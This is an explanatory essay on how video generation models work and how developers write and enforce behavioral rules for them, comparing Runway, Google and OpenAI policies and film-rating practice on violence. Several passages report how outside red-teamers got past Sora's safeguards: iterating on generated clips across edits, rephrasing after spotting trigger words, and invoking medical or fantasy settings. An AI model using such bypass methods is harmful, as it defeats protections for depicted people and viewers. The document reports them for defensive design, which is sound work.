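# Writing and enforcing behavioral specifications for video generation models

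## How video generators work and where rules can act on them

A video generator is a machine-learning model that produces video, now usually with sound, from a written description, an image, a voice recording or another video. Filmmakers use these models to try out scenes before shooting them, and teachers can use them to illustrate a lesson. Other people use them to fake news events, impersonate someone, or make sexual footage of people without their consent. A behavioral specification is the set of written rules for what such a model should make, decline, change or label, including the exceptions.

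Google's *Veo*, the technical report on its Veo 3 model, includes a short passage on "policy and desiderata" that resembles a specification. The policy half covers harmful content that the model should not produce. In the other half, Google commits to following the user's prompt as closely as possible, because a model that refused every request would violate no policy but be useless. A specification therefore has to describe permitted content as carefully as forbidden content. Public rankings also give developers a reason to restrict less. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) covered SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark that gave zero points for any test item a model could not complete because of limits on real people, caps on clip length or content moderation. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 and Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash both lost points this way, so strict enforcement can lower a developer's ranking.

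Prompts also leave most of a scene open, so the generator has to choose every other detail, including faces, clothing and wounds. Google gives the example of a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict". The user hasn't said whether to show a barricade or a mutilated body. If the result is extreme gore, Google considers it a failure of the model, not misuse. Rules for video also have to cover these unrequested details.

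Five parties have a stake in the rules. The developer trains the model and usually writes the specification. A business customer reaches the model through an API, a programming interface, and builds it into a product with users of its own. The user writes the prompt and uploads material. The person depicted is whoever's face, body or voice appears in the clip, and may never have accepted any terms of service. The viewer comes across the clip later, often on a social network, without the prompt that produced it, whereas a text model's answer is mostly read by the person who asked for it. The interests of these parties conflict even in small design decisions. Artists who tried OpenAI's generator Sora before its release found that a visible watermark limited their work. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the company then let paying users download clips without the watermark and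 kept a record of origin in the file's metadata. This helped those users but left viewers without a visible sign that the clips were generated.

The range of available systems changed a good deal in 2026. OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on April 26 and set September 24 as the end date for the API, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) linked the decision to scarce computing power and a narrower company focus. Sora may yet return, since a start-up co-founded by its former research head was in talks in October to adapt the model for filmmakers, though 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), relaying The Information, described no finished deal. Google is replacing Veo with Gemini Omni in its Gemini app, according to its product page, *Gemini Omni*. Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) announced the newest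 version, which makes 15-second clips, on November 5. Seedance 2.5 dates from July, and Runway (2025) offers its Gen-4.5 model on all paid plans. LTX-2 and MiniMax H3 are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters and run them outside the developer's control. 罗's *Sand.ai发布新一代视频生成模型MAGI-2* (2026) reported that Sand.ai's MAGI-2, a still newer model with 480 billion parameters that makes 30-second clips with sound, reached the top of the Artificial Analysis ranking in late November. Sora remains a useful case despite its withdrawal because OpenAI published a fuller account of its safeguards than Google has for Omni.

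### From noise to video

Most video generators whose workings are public are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it until a video is left.

Raw video is too large for diffusion models to process directly. A ten-second clip in 1080p at 24 frames per second, a format listed on Google's developer page *Gemini Omni Flash*, contains about 1.5 billion color values. Developers therefore train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a video into a much smaller block of numbers and the other expands the block back into frames. Engineers call the space of these blocks the latent space. Veo 3 has one autoencoder for video and another for sound.

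The compressed block still has a height, a width and a duration. OpenAI cut Sora's blocks into "spacetime patches", each covering a small area of the picture over a short stretch of time, and fed them to a transformer, the network design behind language models. Patches have the same role as tokens, the fragments of words that a text model processes. Because the network processes many frames together, a character who walks behind a pillar can come out on the other side with the same face and coat.

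Training teaches the network to recognize noise. The software mixes random noise ε into the latent block z of a real clip. In a common formulation, the mixture at noise level t is z_t = a_t·z + b_t·ε, where a_t shrinks and b_t grows as the noise gets stronger. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the clip's caption, and estimates ε. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise over a great many clips. The captions tie words to pictures, so their quality matters a great deal. OpenAI and Google both used AI models to write detailed captions for their training videos.

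To make a new clip, the system begins with a block of pure noise and runs the network on it again and again. Each pass removes some of the estimated noise, and the prompt steers the estimate. Many systems strengthen the steering by calculating two estimates, one with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerating the difference:

estimate = without prompt + w · (with prompt − without prompt), with w greater than 1.

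Engineers can also use this arithmetic to push the result away from a concept, so a rule can have some effect on the generation itself. Veo 3 denoises the picture and sound latents together. Decoders then turn the clean latents into frames and a soundtrack.

A denoising network has no natural way to refuse a bad request because it returns footage for any prompt. A language model can refuse in text, just as it answers in text. For a video generator, another component has to refuse, either before the network runs or after it finishes. A filter also can't stop a clip generated this way at the first bad moment, as it can with text generated word by word, because the network denoises all the seconds of the clip together.

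### Mixed inputs and editing by conversation

Sora and Veo were developed around a simple pattern in which a user enters a prompt and the model returns a clip. Gemini Omni follows this pattern less strictly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a transformer that accepts text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. It is unclear how closely its architecture resembles Veo's, because Google had not disclosed how it relates to Veo 3's when The Next Web published *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026).

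The way people use the model has changed, though. They can combine a photograph, a clip and a voice recording in one request, then revise the result with instructions in ordinary language, each building on the last. Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemini Omni*, demonstrates this with a video of a violinist, first changing the setting and then moving the camera to an over-the-shoulder view. Other developers allow more reference inputs, the files a user supplies alongside the text. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips at once, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026).

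A combination of inputs can be harmful even when each input is harmless on its own. Google's Veo report gives the example of the text "image of a pig" and a video of a person from a marginalized group. Each is harmless alone, but together they make a degrading representation, which a check that reads only the text would miss.

A filter that judges each instruction alone can also miss forbidden content built up over several edits. OpenAI's outside testers found that they could take the most worrying clip they had obtained from Sora, feed it back in as starting material, and work toward forbidden content that no single prompt had produced. Such a filter will miss more in Omni, because carrying one result into the next request is a normal part of using the product rather than an attack technique.

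### One request, nine places to apply a rule

Suppose a user types Google's phrase, "a video of a civil conflict", adds the name of a well-known politician, and uploads her photograph so that the video will show her leading the fighting. A rule can act on this request at nine points: training data, model training, prompt rewriting, the input filter, generation, the output filter, marking, distribution and account penalties.

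Developers can first apply rules when they choose the training data. OpenAI removed the most explicit and violent material, and some hate symbols, from Sora's datasets before training. Google filtered Veo's training videos for safety and removed unsafe captions and personally identifiable information from the annotations. A generator trained on little gore should be worse at producing it. But filtering is coarse, because a model still needs examples of crowds, smoke and uniforms to generate legitimate war films, and it can recombine them into scenes the filtering was meant to prevent.

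Rules can next act during training, when a developer can adjust the network itself to avoid certain content. Public documents contain little detail about this for video. Google's reports on Veo and Omni both have a heading for "post-training" measures, but the measures named there are watermarking and production filters, which act on the output and don't change the network.

After the user submits the prompt, a language model may rewrite it. Sora's rewriter added detail to prompts, removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms, and intervened when a user asked for the style of a living artist. In this example, it would probably delete the politician's name. An input filter checks the prompt and the uploaded files, and can refuse the request. OpenAI combined lists of blocked words with classifiers for text, images and video, and set stricter thresholds for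 image uploads than for text. The photograph might well have stopped the request, because at launch OpenAI allowed only some users to upload pictures of people.

The order of rewriting and filtering matters. In OpenAI's internal tests, the input classifiers could run on the rewritten prompt. If the rewriter has already removed the woman's name, the filter has less to detect, and the user may get a clip of a different woman when the system should have refused.

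During generation, a developer can steer the denoising or withhold a capability altogether. Omni can change what people say in existing footage, but Google has restricted that function while it studies how to offer it safely. Generation also takes long enough that OpenAI could run slower, more precise checks alongside it without making the user wait.

An output filter then examines the finished frames and sound before anyone receives them. Sora's output classifiers looked for nudity, minors, violence and misuse of a person's likeness, and could block the whole video. Only this check can catch gore that nobody requested. But it needs time between making the clip and showing it, and live generation shortens that time. gen-ai.news' *Visko launches Orbis, a new real-time AI video model* (2026) describes a system that streams continuously and takes new prompts as it runs. A filter on such a system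 has to keep up with the stream, and the viewer may already have seen the start of a scene before the filter blocks it.

If the clip passes, the developer can mark it as AI-generated with a visible label, a hidden watermark or signed metadata. Marking is useful for content whose harm depends on context. OpenAI gives the example of a protest scene, which is legitimate in a drama but becomes disinformation when someone presents it as a current event. The company wrote that preventing every such misuse would be neither practical nor advisable.

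A developer that also runs the platform where people watch videos can apply rules again at distribution. OpenAI applied tighter thresholds to Sora's public Explore feed than to clips users made for themselves, so the civil-conflict video could have been acceptable in a private account but unsuitable for the feed. The developer loses this control once someone downloads the video and posts it on another platform.

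Account penalties come last, and they address users' behavior more than single clips. OpenAI took reports from users, used software and human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse, removed videos, and penalized or banned accounts. It also notified users of violations and gave them a chance to respond. Reviewers can spot patterns that a filter checking one prompt at a time would miss, such as forty slightly different attempts to generate a video of the same politician.

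How many of these points the developer controls depends on how it releases the model. In its own app, it controls all nine. When it offers the model through an API, the business customer runs the product and takes over much of the distribution and account handling, but the developer can keep some checks. OpenAI, for example, scanned its API and enterprise traffic for child sexual abuse material unless a customer met strict criteria for removing the scan. When the developer releases the model's weights, only its choices about training data and training are sure to carry over to the downloaded copy. Whoever downloads the model decides whether to run any filters, and can train it further on material that the developer left out. Open-weight models are no longer among the weakest video generators. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reported in November that at least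 one ranked among the top three for quality.

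## Writing rules for refusal, honesty and harm avoidance

A video generator's rules have to be worded so that software and human reviewers reach the same decision about a clip, since both apply them. Runway (2026) checks users' inputs and outputs with automated systems and human reviewers, and the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a similar combination. If a classifier and a reviewer disagree, users can't predict what they may make, and the developer can't measure whether the rule works.

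Runway's usage policy limits sexually suggestive content, including content featuring underwear or lingerie, "in some cases". This is too vague to apply consistently. A clothing brand can't tell whether its underwear advertisement is allowed, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about it. Someone labeling clips to train a classifier would have to decide for themselves which cases the rule covers.

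### The parts of a rule

A complete rule covers what the clip depicts, whom it depicts, how realistic it looks, the context of the request, the audience, what the system does in response, and any exceptions.

Google's rule on celebrities covers several of these parts in one line: the person, the degree of realism, the response and the exception. In its documentation for businesses that use Veo, Google Cloud describes a filter that rejects requests for "a photorealistic representation of a prominent person", with an exception for approved projects. A cartoon of a president seems to fall outside the rule. But Google doesn't define "prominent" there, and a reviewer in Ohio may not recognize a Peruvian cabinet minister whom the classifier has been trained to identify.

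A rule that depends on realism is easier to write than to enforce. For Sora, OpenAI decided to reject images of realistic children and allow fictitious ones, such as cartoons and sketches, if they were not sexual. Most people could apply that rule without training, but in OpenAI's tests, its classifier caught 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children and also wrongly flagged 323 of 1,050 fictitious ones, almost a third. Rule writers should check whether their classifier can detect a distinction before they settle on it.

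Rules that depend on context are harder to apply. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lists five kinds of misleading activity, four of which count only if the user acts "in order to deceive". The frames of a clip don't show the user's purpose. A reviewer might guess it from the user's history, but a classifier that receives only the frames can't. A rule of this kind should name the evidence that counts, such as a sentence in the prompt, a logo in an uploaded image or an instruction from earlier in the conversation.

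A rule should specify the audience, because a clip can suit one group and not another. For example, OpenAI offered Sora only to adults and still set tighter limits for the public feed. The rule should also specify how the system responds, or one filter may block a request that another component rewrites without notice.

Examples clarify what the definitions leave open. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, follows many of its rules with sample requests and with answers marked as compliant or as violations. In the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), one user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter, and the model should calculate it. Another user wants the same figure in order to buy enough explosives, and the model should refuse. The requests differ in one fact, which shows the reader exactly where the line is.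 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticized many of the examples that OpenAI added in October 2026 because their answers were obvious and did not help with difficult cases. Rules for video need pairs of examples close to the boundary between what the model should generate and what it should refuse.

### Ways to refuse

When a request breaks a rule, the system can block it, rewrite the prompt, make a milder version, ask the user a question, or make the clip and restrict who can see it.

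Blocking suits content that no change would make acceptable. The user knows the outcome and the developer can count the cases. It suits small problems poorly, because a filmmaker may lose an entire shot over one logo. In live generation, a block interrupts the video. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a system that Runway has tested. The system scans frames in under half a second and halts the stream if it finds harmful content. It then checks the complete video, since a frame that looks fine alone may be a problem in context. The user can't download or share the video until this check is done, so they could watch a whole clip and still not receive the file.

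Rewriting the prompt lets the user keep working. It suits requests where the forbidden element is incidental. For example, Sora's rewriter would have described a soft-drink brand on a café table in generic terms. Rewriting is a poor fit when the forbidden element is the whole point of the request.

A milder version keeps most of the scene and drops the part that breaks the rule. In one example from the 2025 Spec, a user wants a story about two people having sex on a train. The approved answer explains that the model can't create sexually explicit content, then offers a story without the explicit details. A video service could do the same with a battle by moving the wounds out of frame and adding a note about the change. Because a clip takes far more time and computing power than a paragraph, the service should describe the milder version and wait for the user to agree before generating it.

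Asking works well for details that the user left open. With Google's "civil conflict" prompt, asking whether to show a barricade or a battlefield might prevent gore that nobody wanted. But under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the model should never ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI prefers to assume good intentions in unclear cases. Such a question would also fail to catch dishonest users, who would give the acceptable answer.

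Restricting circulation suits clips that do harm only when they reach an audience. The service could keep a satirical clip in the user's private library without a share button. This gives the user more freedom than blocking the clip would, but anyone who records the screen can still share it.

### How much a refusal should explain

Veo's refusals on Google's business platform combine a short message with a numeric support code. In Google Cloud's published sample, the message attributes the failure to the input image, invites feedback in case of an error, and ends with the code 15236754. The message doesn't mention that this code is for celebrity content. The customer has to look that up in a table that sorts 25 codes into 12 categories, including child, celebrity, hate, violence and third-party content.

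The customer learns which input failed and roughly why. That may be enough to replace a photograph of a real senator with an invented face. But the celebrity category covers both a famous face and a project that lacks approval, so the customer can't tell which one caused the problem. Two other categories, "Other" and "Video safety violation", give almost no reason. The person who typed the prompt may learn even less, because the business customer decides what its app displays.

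A partial refusal is easier to miss. Google's documentation explains that if a customer receives fewer videos than they requested, the filters blocked some of the output. If someone requests four clips and receives three, the prompt evidently passed but one clip did not, perhaps because the generator added gore that the prompt didn't ask for. Delivering three acceptable clips is better than rejecting the whole request. However, a user who hasn't read the documentation could mistake the missing clip for a technical fault, and the number of clips doesn't show which category of content was blocked. A message such as "1 of 4 clips withheld: violence" would solve both problems.

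A good argument for explaining less is that a message naming the offending word would spare an attacker most of the trial and error. The outside testers who attacked Sora made many attempts, noticed which words set off the safeguards, and rephrased their prompts until some got through. Naming only the category and the input that triggered the refusal seems a fair compromise, since an honest user can act on it and an attacker still has to find the threshold. For the worst content, even the category can stay vague. Google, for example, puts five codes under one label, "Prohibited content", which covers child safety and "other sensitive content".

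### Three duties of honesty

For a text model, honesty mostly concerns the model's own statements. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's current definition of honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A video generator makes few such statements, but its developer should still tell users what the system changed or blocked, let viewers know that footage is synthetic, and avoid fabricating records of real events.

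Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the model must not quietly follow higher-level instructions that materially change its answer if doing so would mislead the user. In OpenAI's example, a business customer allows only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometers, because giving kilometers without comment would violate the rule.

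Sora's prompt rewriter passed this test when it added detail to a short prompt, because it filled in what the user had left open. But deleting a politician's name changes what the user asked for, and OpenAI's system card doesn't mention telling the user. A text user would see that the answer was in the wrong unit, but without notice, a user who receives a clip of a stranger can't tell whether the model drew the politician badly or a rule removed her name.

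In OpenAI's defense, the Sora card is older than this edition of the Spec, and the Spec makes an exception for instructions explicitly marked as confidential. But OpenAI had published that Sora removed names, so confidentiality was a weak reason not to tell the affected user. The service could have shown the rewritten prompt or added a sentence such as "We removed the name of a public figure."

The duty to viewers concerns people who never used the system. Developers can meet it by marking generated clips, and Google makes users partly responsible by banning them from deceptively claiming that a human alone made a generated clip. Even a harmless clip, such as one of a deer on a trampoline, violates the duty if it is unlabeled.

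Fabricating a record is more serious. A clip becomes a false record when it imitates a recording of something that supposedly happened, with a date stamp, a broadcaster's logo or the display of a police body camera. A studio that generates a riot for a drama isn't lying. Labeling a false record reduces the danger only while the label stays attached, so a specification needs a rule against generating false records in addition to the rule about marking.

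### Drafting a rule for a protest scene

Some footage is harmful in itself, so a rule can judge it by its content. A faked nude of a colleague harms her even if it is prominently labeled, and no caption makes sexual imagery of a child acceptable. Other footage does harm through how people use it, which a rule can't judge from the clip alone. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI cites spam and scams as examples of misuse that is hard to prevent through a model's behavior, because it depends on what people do with the content afterward. The company deals with such misuse mainly at the system level.

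The protest scene in OpenAI's Sora card, legitimate in a drama and deceptive as news, belongs to this group. An obvious first draft of a rule for it is:

> Do not generate misleading footage of protests.

No classifier can apply this, because the scene misleads only when someone adds a false claim about it. Reviewers would have to guess what each user plans to do. A second draft removes the guesswork:

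> Do not generate realistic footage of protests.

Now a person and a classifier would mostly agree, but the rule forbids every film about a revolution. A third draft, close to Google's approach, brings back the purpose:

> Do not generate realistic footage of protests in order to deceive.

This protects filmmakers, but it only catches users who announce their plans. A better draft names the evidence and includes the other parts of a rule:

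> The system may generate realistic protest scenes, including clashes with police, and marks every clip as AI-generated. It blocks a clip if the user says it will be passed off as real. It also blocks a clip that imitates a news report or an authentic recording if the scene shows a real event or a named real place in the present. The evidence for a block may come from the prompt, uploaded files, earlier instructions in the session or the finished frames. When the system refuses, it names the element that caused the block and offers to generate the scene without it. As an exception, the system may reconstruct a past event if the word "reconstruction" stays on screen throughout. Clips of named real places stay out of the public feed until a reviewer approves them.

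Under this rule, the model generates a scene for a screenwriter who wants a crowd to storm an invented palace. It refuses a request for a live report on tonight's riots in Lyon with a real broadcaster's logo, and offers the same scene in a fictional city on a fictional channel. A documentary maker can show a march from 1968 with the label. The rule covers the whole session, so if a user makes an innocent street scene in Lyon and adds the logo three edits later, the model refuses that edit. The rule doesn't apply to cartoons, and recognizable politicians come under the separate rules on likeness.

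The rule still allows a user to request shaky phone footage of a crowd fighting police at night without naming a place, and anyone could later post the clip as news from any city. A stricter rule would close this gap but also block an ordinary film shot, so the remaining protection has to come from marking the clip, from the platforms where people post it, and from penalties for users who deceive. OpenAI accepted a similar gap for Sora.

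Filters can enforce the parts of the rule that depend on evidence in the request, at least under test conditions. OpenAI built a filter for deceptive election content that looked for signs of intent across text and video inputs. In a test on about 500 examples, it caught 98.23 percent of the violating items, and 88.80 percent of the items it flagged were real violations. OpenAI based the test on synthetic prompts, and real propagandists probably state their aims less openly.

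The draft would still need testing. Two reviewers and the classifier could judge the same hundred requests separately, and each disagreement would point to a phrase that needs work. "Named real place" is a likely candidate, because a prompt might put the Eiffel Tower behind the crowd without mentioning Paris.

### How three published policies compare

Runway, Google and OpenAI organize their public rules quite differently. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the Spec's current structure on October 29, 2026.

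| | Runway | Google | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Users | Users | The company's GPT models, and the public |
| Version | March 2026, with an update in November | December 2024 | October 2026 |
| Organized by | Topic of the content | Type of activity | Five values |
| Exceptions | No general clause in March | One clause for the whole policy | Depend on each rule's level of authority |

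Runway's list is the easiest to turn into labels for a classifier, because much of it describes things visible in a frame, such as dismemberment or exposed organs. Its weakness in March was that it had no exceptions, so the ban on "graphic violence", read literally, covered a good deal of ordinary cinema. According to gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026), Runway's November update explicitly accepts sword fights, shootouts and horror, which brings the written rules closer to what its systems already allowed. Filmmakers, who had found the moderation inconsistent or too strict, can now report wrong decisions.

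Google's policy covers all kinds of generative AI, and Google DeepMind applies it to Gemini Omni Flash. Its closing clause lets Google make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* presented this wording in an update that did not change enforcement, which suggests that Google was already making such exceptions. The clause is only somewhat useful to a documentary maker, because Google "may" grant an exception and the user can't know in advance whether it will. The clause also applies to the whole policy, including the ban on content related to child sexual abuse. Google surely doesn't intend an artistic exception there, and a careful draft would list the bans that allow no exceptions.

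OpenAI has separate rules for people and models. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, hold users accountable for misuse and warn that they may lose access. The Model Spec covers the models' behavior. Its five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America describes harm minimization as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. These two parts roughly match the difference between content that is harmful in itself and content that causes harm through its use.

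Mowshowitz found the Spec similar to its predecessor despite the new arrangement. It still consists of rules, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character. The Spec's chain of command is also fundamentally the same, and gives each rule a level that determines who can override it. Nobody can override a "root" rule. Only OpenAI can vary a "system" rule, for example by the user's age. Business customers can change "developer" rules, users can change "user" rules, and even hints from context can override a "guideline". In the 2025 edition, the ban on erotica and extreme gore was a system rule, while the rule against insulting people was a user rule, so a balding professor could ask for jokes about himself. A video developer could adopt these levels almost unchanged, and Google would have avoided the problem with its exceptions clause by using them.

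The Spec contains less direct guidance on video. In the 2025 edition, the rule on erotica and gore explicitly covers images and sound, with exceptions for scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts. In a comment on this rule, OpenAI categorically rejects sexual deepfakes. Instructions inside an uploaded image have no authority by default, so the system shouldn't treat words in a reference picture as commands. Several examples involve video as an input, including one in which the assistant warns a user working under unstable scaffolding. The privacy rule covers information such as a mayor's personal phone number, but it offers little help in deciding whether a generator may show the mayor's face.

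One of the 2025 rules transfers badly to video. OpenAI lets its models transform sensitive material that the user supplies, such as by translating it, if they add no new disallowed content. It reasons that the extra harm is minimal because the user already has the material. A translation can meet that condition, but a generator that animates a photograph has to invent every movement and everything the camera didn't capture, and these additions may cause the harm. OpenAI also has its models assume that users hold the rights to what they upload. Runway's ban on using another person's image without permission suits photographs better.

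The Spec can govern a language model that rewrites prompts or passes requests to a generator, but it can't directly govern a denoising network. Mowshowitz noted a new rule that GPT should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. Under that rule, a chatbot that must not describe a scene should not send it to a video tool either. Even for text, the Spec describes a goal, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI acknowledges its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

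### Firm prohibitions or judgment in context

Firm prohibitions are predictable and harder for attackers to exploit. An exception for a legitimate context encourages people to fake the context. Sora's testers found that medical, science-fiction and fantasy settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added further protection. Similarly, under the 2025 Spec, the model doesn't tailor political arguments to a user who describes himself and asks it to change his own vote, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they want to manipulate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues more broadly for fixed authority. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It wants them to follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case.

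The argument for judgment is that nobody can list every scene in advance. A fixed ban treats a war film and a militia recruitment video alike if they show the same explosion. In its October announcement, OpenAI wrote that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Artists who tested Sora also convinced the company that a storytelling tool needs more flexibility on some sensitive subjects than ChatGPT does. Runway reached a similar conclusion about sword fights.

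Firm bans suit clips that are harmful in themselves, because context can't excuse them and case-by-case judgment adds risk with little benefit. But a firm ban blocks a lot of legitimate work when the harm depends on how the clip is used. In those cases, a language model given the prompt, the files and the earlier edits can make better decisions than a list of forbidden objects.

Judging a request still requires better evidence of its purpose than the user's word, since anyone can type "for a documentary". Google's list of approved projects is one solution, because approval depends on the customer rather than the wording of the prompt. But a studio with a business account can apply much more easily than a student making a first film, who may have an equally good reason to show the same scene.

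## Setting limits on violence and gore

A ban on all violence would rule out war films, crime dramas and many fairy tales, so developers usually ban only "graphic" violence. The rule then depends on that word to distinguish a sword fight from a beheading. Runway's March policy used the word without defining it. Adobe defines it, and its definitions are a good starting point for a rule that both classifiers and reviewers could apply.

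### Adobe's two scales

Adobe grades violence and gore separately. Violence is physical force, threatened or actual, that causes or is very likely to cause injury, death or psychological harm. Gore is blood, other bodily fluids, mutilation and dismemberment, in animals as well as people.

| Grade | Violence | Gore |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Cartoon, fantasy and science-fiction violence, and fights, with little or no gore | Very little blood, no dead bodies |
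| Moderate | Brief and infrequent detail, without dwelling on pain or injury | Large amounts of blood on bodies and clothing, surface wounds |
| Graphic | Death, serious injury or probably lethal violence in detail | Extensive blood, wounds, organs or mutilated body parts, with some realism |

Separate scales for violence and gore work better than a single scale because a scene can be high on one and low on the other, as with graphic surgery or a bloodless strangling.

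Adobe never permits "illegal or extreme violent content", which includes torture, terrorist acts, child abuse, animal abuse and self-harm, along with credible threats and anything that promotes or glorifies violent acts. Adobe can restrict the account of someone who publishes it. For graphic violence, graphic gore, and moderate violence combined with moderate or graphic gore, the decision depends on where the work appears. If someone publishes it without a visibility control, such as a wall that hides mature content, Adobe removes it or marks it as private or mature. The company may make exceptions for documentary and educational content, fine art and newsworthy images.

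Adobe wrote this policy for work that people publish on its services, and states that it doesn't intend to restrict what they create. A developer who borrows the grades for a generator has to adapt them, because a moderator of published work grades a finished clip, while an input filter has only a prompt such as "a duel to the death", which could produce any grade from mild to graphic. The developer therefore has to set a maximum grade for the output, have the prompt rewriter aim to stay within it, and have the output filter check the result.

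The exceptions also change for generated video. A news photograph of a bombing deserves protection because it records a real event, which generated footage of the same bombing does not do. The educational exception carries over better, since an accurate anatomy animation teaches the same thing however it was made. The visibility rule carries over only while the clip stays on the developer's service, because the developer can't control who sees a downloaded file.

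Adobe's own rule for generation is much shorter. In its guidelines, Adobe (2026) tells users of its generative features not to "glorify graphic violence or gore", and gives no grades. The policy on published work defines glorification as representing something as admirable, especially unjustifiably. By that definition, Adobe should allow a bleak scene of a massacre but block a triumphant beheading, even if the massacre is far bloodier. But a user in the Adobe forum thread *More specific feedback needed when generative AI prompts violate user guidelines* quoted a list of banned topics that included "graphic violence or gore" without the verb, which would rule out the massacre scene too.

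### Runway's clause and its revision

Runway's rule on gore is easier to check than Adobe's because it names body parts and injuries. Runway's March 2026 policy prohibits "dismemberment, beheadings, mutilations, and exposed organs/bones/muscle", so a labeler can check whether a clip shows an exposed bone. The rest of the section is less precise. It bans content that "depicts" terrorism, which taken literally excludes any thriller about a hijacking, and it bans depictions of animal abuse whether or not the clip promotes it. Runway also applies a stricter standard when a clip shows a child, so a fistfight that would be allowed between adults might be prohibited between twelve-year-olds, but the policy doesn't specify how much stricter the standard is.

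The November update addressed the loosest term, "graphic violence", by accepting sword fights, shootouts and horror. According to gen-ai.news, fictional violence common in mainstream storytelling is now acceptable unless it is designed to cause real-world harm. The remaining limits include "graphic gore without context", which suggests that some gore could be allowed in context. The March list made no such allowance. It is unclear whether a war film would provide enough context to show a severed arm.

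A filmmaker has few ways to supply that context from outside the clip. Runway's help page *Why is my input getting content moderated?* says support staff can't exempt an account or a subject from moderation, whatever the project's purpose. The context therefore has to be clear from the prompt, the uploaded files or the clip itself.

The update also gives users a more structured way to report clips that were wrongly blocked or wrongly allowed. *How can I provide feedback if I think I'm receiving improper content moderation warnings?* describes a feedback button that Runway already had on the error message for blocked generations. A developer that adjusted its thresholds using only complaints about blocked clips would tend to loosen them, and reports of violent clips that should have been blocked help correct for this.

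### What film classifiers consider

Film classifiers have been setting limits on violence for far longer than AI developers have. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), the UK's independent film and video regulator, revises its guidelines every four to five years and consulted 12,000 people for the latest edition. Its examiners consider how detailed the violence is, whether it looks realistic, comic or fantastical, how often it occurs in the work as a whole, and its context. They also consider whether a scene dwells on a victim's suffering, shows a technique that viewers could easily copy, or glamorizes easily obtained weapons such as knives.

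At 12A, the rating for films that younger children may see only with an adult, moderate violence is acceptable if it doesn't dwell on detail. At 15, violence can be strong, and context can justify even the strongest gore, but there should be no "sustained focus on the infliction of pain". At 18, the BBFC generally lets adults choose for themselves, except where material risks causing harm.

Two films from the BBFC's guide show the difference between a 15 and an 18. *The Suicide Squad* (2021) contains beheadings and bodies torn apart in detail, but received a 15. The BBFC cited its dark comedy, fantasy setting and fast action, and members of the public agreed with the rating in the board's 2024 research. Quentin Tarantino's *Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood* (2019) is also darkly comic, but it received an 18. In one scene, a man slams a woman's head against walls and furniture until much of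 her face caves in. The repetition, brutality and lack of a fantasy setting explain the higher rating better than the amount of blood does, since both films are very gory.

Runway's March list would exclude the strongest scenes in both films, so it denied adult filmmakers images that a British fifteen-year-old can see in a cinema. Read literally, it would even exclude a moment in Disney's *Moana (Live Action)* (2026) in which a fantasy creature briefly loses a limb. The BBFC's headline advice for that film is "mild threat". A rule against dismemberment should at least specify whether it covers fantasy creatures.

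The BBFC's approach doesn't fully carry over to video generators, though. Its examiners watch the whole film, and the comic tone of *The Suicide Squad* builds up over two hours. A generator makes a clip of perhaps 15 seconds, so a clip of a man being torn in half lacks that comic context. A developer could partly fix this by letting the system consider a script or the earlier shots in a project. Age ratings also depend on someone checking ages at the cinema or the shop, and nobody does that for a clip reposted on a social network.

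### What motion and sound add

A photograph of an injury shows one instant, usually after the blow, while video can show the blow landing, the victim's reaction and everything that follows. Adobe therefore bases its grades on both the moment of violence and the visible injury.

Leaving out the moment of contact can lower the grade considerably. In *Wonka* (2023), a policeman swings a truncheon at the hero's head, and the film cuts away before it lands. The BBFC rated the film PG, partly because the scene is played for laughs. A prompt rewriter could do the same by adding "cut before the blow lands" to a request that would otherwise exceed the limit. The output filter would still have to check the result, since the generator might show the impact anyway.

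Sound can convey an injury that the frames don't show. In *Shang-Chi and the Legend of the Ten Rings* (2021), which the BBFC rated 12A, a soldier lands upside down with a noise like breaking bones, while dust and quick movement hide the more graphic details. Replacing the crack with a long scream would make the scene much more disturbing without changing any of the frames. Guard models that judge violence therefore need the soundtrack as well as the frames.

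Length and repetition matter for a similar reason. One punch and thirty punches can look the same in any single frame, so the final check on the whole clip that McDowell described is especially useful for violence. A filter that samples a few frames is better at finding a wound than at measuring how long someone suffers. Checks can also be too slow for live generation. Runway's takes half a second, and a blade can land in that time.

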